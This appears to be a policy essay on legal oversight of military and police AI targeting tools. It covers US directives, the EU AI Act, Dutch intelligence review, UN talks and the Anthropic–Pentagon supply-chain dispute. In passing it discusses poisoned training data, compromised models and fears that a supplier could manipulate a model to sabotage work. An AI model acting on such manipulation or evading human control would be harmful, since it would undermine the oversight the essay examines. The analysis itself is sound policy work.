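Software might also have saved the baker. A program could have flagged the change in how the phone's owner used it, blocked the recommendation until someone checked the second database, and warned that two other people were in the van. It could run these checks for every name, without the fatigue or desire for revenge that can affect people. Software might have saved the Minab school too, since it is well suited to comparing old and new satellite images.

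The law could eventually favour tools that find outdated entries, because an army would find it harder to dismiss a check as not feasible if it takes a program a few seconds than if it takes an analyst two hours. An army that has a reliable tool of this kind but uses its software only to find more targets would have trouble defending that choice.

Any benefit also depends on how many attacks the software makes possible. Suppose it cuts the share of wrong targets from 20% to 10%. If the army then carries out 400 strikes instead of 100, it hits 40 wrong targets instead of 20. A lawyer who examined each strike separately might still see an improvement, because the rules on proportionality and most precautions apply to each attack rather than to the total harm of a campaign.

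Elisenda Calvet-Martínez and Andrea Farrés-Jiménez wrote in a 2026 article, cited by Human Rights Watch, that the speed and volume of recommendations can overwhelm operators and encourage expediency. In a 2025 article, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo examined legal problems throughout the targeting cycle, not just at the final approval. Dorsey has also written about the risk that numerical estimates will erode human judgement about proportionality. If a supplier and two children are in a van, for example, software can estimate the number of people but can't settle whether killing the supplier would justify the children's deaths.

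Human Rights Watch adds that users may be unable to tell when a system's conclusions are unreliable, either on the screen or in later reports. They then apply the law to information they cannot check. The colonel could have weighed the military advantage and the risk to civilians carefully and still reached the wrong answer, because the information on his screen was about the phone's previous owner.

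Better records are probably the most realistic benefit, and some of Maven's defenders already cite them in its favour. But a log that held only the score of 94 and the analyst's recommendation would make her look like the main cause of the baker's death. Investigators would also need to know who set the threshold and the time limit, and what the results of the accuracy test were. The log would help the family only if someone outside the chain of command could read it.

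## What the written rules require and who checks compliance

Few written rules cover software that only recommends targets, and even fewer let an outsider check how an army or intelligence agency used it. The table shows whether each of the main rules covers decision-support systems, requires records of AI use, provides a check from outside the organisation, and gives the affected person a remedy.

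| Rules | Cover systems that only recommend | Records | Outside check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | No | Tests and senior approval of each weapon | None | None |
| US national-security AI framework (2024) | Yes | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | None | None |
| US civilian-harm policy | Only through the harm a strike causes | Assessments of harm, not of software | None | Voluntary payments |
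| EU AI Act | Yes for police, no for defence and national security | Logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | National regulators | Complaints and some explanations |
| Dutch intelligence law | Through the data they use | Written requests to use intrusive powers | Two independent bodies | Binding rulings on complaints |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Disputed | Internal review before use | None | None |
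| UN resolutions on military AI | Yes, but not binding | None | None | None |

### American policy

Directive 3000.09 does not forbid weapons that find and attack targets on their own. It requires senior Pentagon officials to review whether such a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center points out that a weapon may meet this standard even if people decide only where and how to use it. The June 2026 order set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive, but no revised version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

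A White House memorandum of October 2024 and the framework issued with it cover more than weapons. Under the framework, agencies may not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and supervision by trained staff. Software that classifies people as suspected terrorists counts as high-impact and requires extra safeguards. But agencies can waive safeguards that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", according to the Brennan Center. A commander who wants 1,000 targets in a day could easily argue that a slow test is such an impediment.

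It is unclear how far agencies still follow the framework. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025 and has since issued his own orders, but the Brennan Center listed the memorandum among existing safeguards in March 2026.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme dealt with the consequences of strikes, whatever technology the military had used. It began with a 2022 action plan, which followed the Kabul drone strike and press investigations into other civilian deaths. The plan placed specialists in military commands to help the commands avoid harming civilians, investigate reports of harm and respond to victims. It also created a centre to collect lessons, and Congress then wrote the centre into law.

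If the 90% cut reported by Michigan Public applies to the roughly 166 positions the programme had filled, fewer than 20 remain. Even before the cut, the programme's assessments did not examine how software had contributed to the selection of a target, which helps explain why the military could not say whether AI played a part in the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military can offer condolence payments, but families have no right to them.

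### Rules for buying the software

The Pentagon could also build record-keeping and human control into targeting software when buying it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tests whether the Pentagon's standard procedure for acquiring software requires this. It takes two examples through the planning phase and compares the guidance available for each. One is an imaginary programme, partly modelled on Maven, whose software combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. The other is an ordinary flight-planning program.

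The targeting software had explicit guidance only for testing. The rules on data, traceability, updates and human oversight were relevant but too vague for different offices to apply consistently. The core procedure contains no document dedicated to human oversight. Separate papers on responsible AI cover it, but a programme can start development without showing that operators will be able to overrule the software or switch it off.

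The procedure also doesn't clearly require a record of the data and model behind each software release. Without one, investigators might be unable to tell whether a wrong recommendation came from poisoned training data, a compromised model or an ordinary security flaw. The procedure doesn't set a level of accuracy below which the software should be retrained or approved again. These gaps caused little trouble for the flight planner, because anyone can check a route against the fuel, weight and weather data.

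A single analyst assigned the ratings, and the study examined rules rather than real programmes, which may do more or less than the rules require. One of the more helpful documents in the study, a White House budget office memorandum on buying AI, exempts national security systems. The guidance on human oversight is mainly in the responsible-AI papers, which the Pentagon's leaders now view with some suspicion. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section on responsible AI subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

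Maven became a programme of record two months later, which should subject it to regular budget and acquisition reviews but gives the public no new information about errors. In a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, Brian Hudson notes that no rule requires the military to pause a targeting system after it contributes to grave civilian harm. He proposes a temporary suspension in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation.

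One objection to a pause is that troops under fire may depend on the same system. Limiting the pause to comparable missions partly answers this, because the military could stop using Maven for planned strikes on buildings but keep using it to locate incoming rockets. The review and the explanation would not require a pause.

### Proposals in Congress

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias give some support to this claim, which challenges the main assurance officials give about Maven.

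By then, the House Armed Services Committee had added a provision to its defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. According to Hudson's commentary, it would require the Pentagon's AI policy to cover software that supports or significantly shapes target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. That would close the largest gap in Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. The Pentagon would still supervise itself, and the provision doesn't require an automatic pause or guarantee a public explanation after a disaster. Congress often changes or drops committee provisions before a defence bill becomes law.

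### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can try to set limits by contract where the law leaves gaps. Anthropic did this with Claude, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In his January 2026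 strategy, Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers and would never let a supplier hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The court later remarked that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

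Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the military can buy Americans' location and financial records from commercial brokers without a warrant, and software can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

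The Pentagon held that the government, not a company, decides how the military uses its tools within the law. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

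Officers have good reason to want clear terms before a war, because during one they cannot stop to ask a company's lawyers whether a certain drone counts as autonomous. That need would justify choosing another supplier, which Anthropic agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It is a much weaker justification for trying to stop every defence contractor from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

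### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the first of the two laws. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

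A senior Pentagon official nevertheless reaffirmed the blacklist a week later (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. The decision lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

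The judges disagreed about the risk of sabotage as well as the wording of two laws. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after the designation and later discussed using its newer model, Mythos. This is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The Washington majority gave more weight to the defence secretary's judgement about the risks of a new technology. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation, reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI suppliers during a war.

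Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

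The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Supplier contracts as oversight

Even if Anthropic wins, its contract terms will remain a weak form of oversight. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version of the model records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an officer had used Claude to analyse the phone records of a million Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

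The two limits also did not restrict most target selection. Under them, Claude could rank buildings for a commander to approve, since a person still made the final decision. It could also help monitor foreigners, because the ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans and would not have protected people in Gaza or Pakistan. A person who is wrongly targeted isn't a party to the contract and normally has no way to enforce it.

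Suppliers have more power when they host the service themselves. Microsoft was able to examine its own business records and switch off some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, but it did so only after journalists published leaked documents. A customer who loses one supplier can also look for another, a point Hegseth made when he told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns. A limit that one company sets will hold only if its competitors insist on it too, or if the law requires it.

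Contracts would be more useful if the government used them to strengthen its own oversight. It could require the supplier to log every recommendation, store the exact version of the model that produced it, and give inspectors access to both. These terms would not depend on the supplier's conscience, but the government would have to be willing to be inspected.

### Europe's ban on predicting crime from profiles

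Unlike most of the American policies, the EU's AI Act is a binding law covering software that only makes recommendations. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or a personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

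A police force therefore may not use AI to rank a town's residents by how likely they are to commit burglary, based on their age, address, debts and family background. If a witness has seen one of them climbing out of a window, detectives may use AI to help assess the evidence against that person. Chicago's model would be a harder case because its developers could argue that arrests for violence are verifiable facts. However, an arrest five years ago is not evidence that somebody is involved in a crime today.

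The ban also covers only predictions about people, so customs officers can still forecast where drugs are likely to be, for instance from known trafficking routes. The act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover points lists like those in London and Los Angeles, although they caused many of the same problems as Chicago's statistical model.

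Many other police and immigration tools count as high-risk. They must keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight. Regulators, usually the national data protection authority, can inspect them. People can complain to a regulator and, in many cases, demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were to start in August 2026. A July amendment postponed them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

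The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. The act can cover a face recognition program when police use it to find a thief, but not when an intelligence service uses the same program to follow a suspected spy. A European army could use a system like Lavender without breaching the act, though the army would still have to follow the law of war.

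Other European law can apply to some of these cases. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that states may not use self-learning systems to screen airline passengers under the EU's passenger-data law. One of its reasons was that it may be impossible to explain why such a system flagged a passenger, which could leave that person without an effective remedy in court. On this reasoning, a score that nobody can explain is a legal problem even if it is accurate.

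### A Dutch order to delete data

Outsiders can supervise secret services, as they do in the Netherlands. Under a 2017 law, the country's civilian and military intelligence services need approval from an independent commission before they hack a computer or tap internet cables. A second body, the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services, can examine their files and systems afterwards. Its separate complaints department can issue binding orders.

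The services had used hacking to obtain bulk datasets, large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to them. The law gave them at most 18 months to decide which data were relevant and required them to delete the rest. Instead, they declared entire datasets relevant, which allowed them to keep everything. In 2020 the review committee reported that this was unlawful. Its reports do not bind ministers, however, and the services kept the data.

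The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom then filed a complaint. In June 2022 the complaints department upheld it and ordered the services to delete five datasets containing information about millions of people. The group did not have to prove that the services had targeted any particular person. In the United States, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem lost their cases because they could not prove enough about what the government had done to them.

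The order concerned data, not a scoring model, but a search like SKYNET's is possible only if an agency holds records on millions of people who are not suspects. Inspectors who can have such records deleted can therefore prevent some scoring without having to understand the model.

A temporary Dutch law in force since July 2024 has loosened the rules. It lets the services keep bulk datasets for longer and lets ministers appeal against the oversight bodies' binding decisions. The committee's powers also cover only the intelligence services. It can examine how military intelligence collected and used data, but it does not judge a commander's decision to bomb a building.

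### Reviews of new weapons

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine, before using a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether doing so would be unlawful. The United States and Israel have not joined it, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

States disagree about whether the duty covers software that recommends targets. A government can classify such software as office equipment because it doesn't damage anything itself. But if an army chooses most of its targets from a program's list, the program is a large part of its method of warfare. Applying the duty to these programs fits the purpose of the rule better, because a defect in the list can lead to as many deaths as a defect in a missile.

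Even a state that reviews such software may learn little from the review. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, which leaves legal reviewers without adequate information. It also argues that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A review covers only the current version of the software, and developers may retrain the model a month later. Government lawyers carry out these reviews and seldom publish them, so the reviews provide no outside check.

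### Talks at the United Nations

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons separately from military AI in general. The broader talks cover decision-support systems and have produced only non-binding texts. A UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

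Groups of states have also made voluntary declarations. An American-led one from 2023 expressly covers decision-support systems and calls for documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit. That would help an army investigate itself but would not help a court or a bereaved family. Human Rights Watch criticises the declarations for abstract language about "responsibility", which it fears could obscure duties that states already have. It wants governments to require traceability and give victims accessible ways to obtain redress.

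On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

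The experts' working definition covers weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. If they keep it, the new rules will not cover systems that only recommend targets. An army could obey the rules and still bomb the homes of people on a list like Lavender's, if an officer approved each name.
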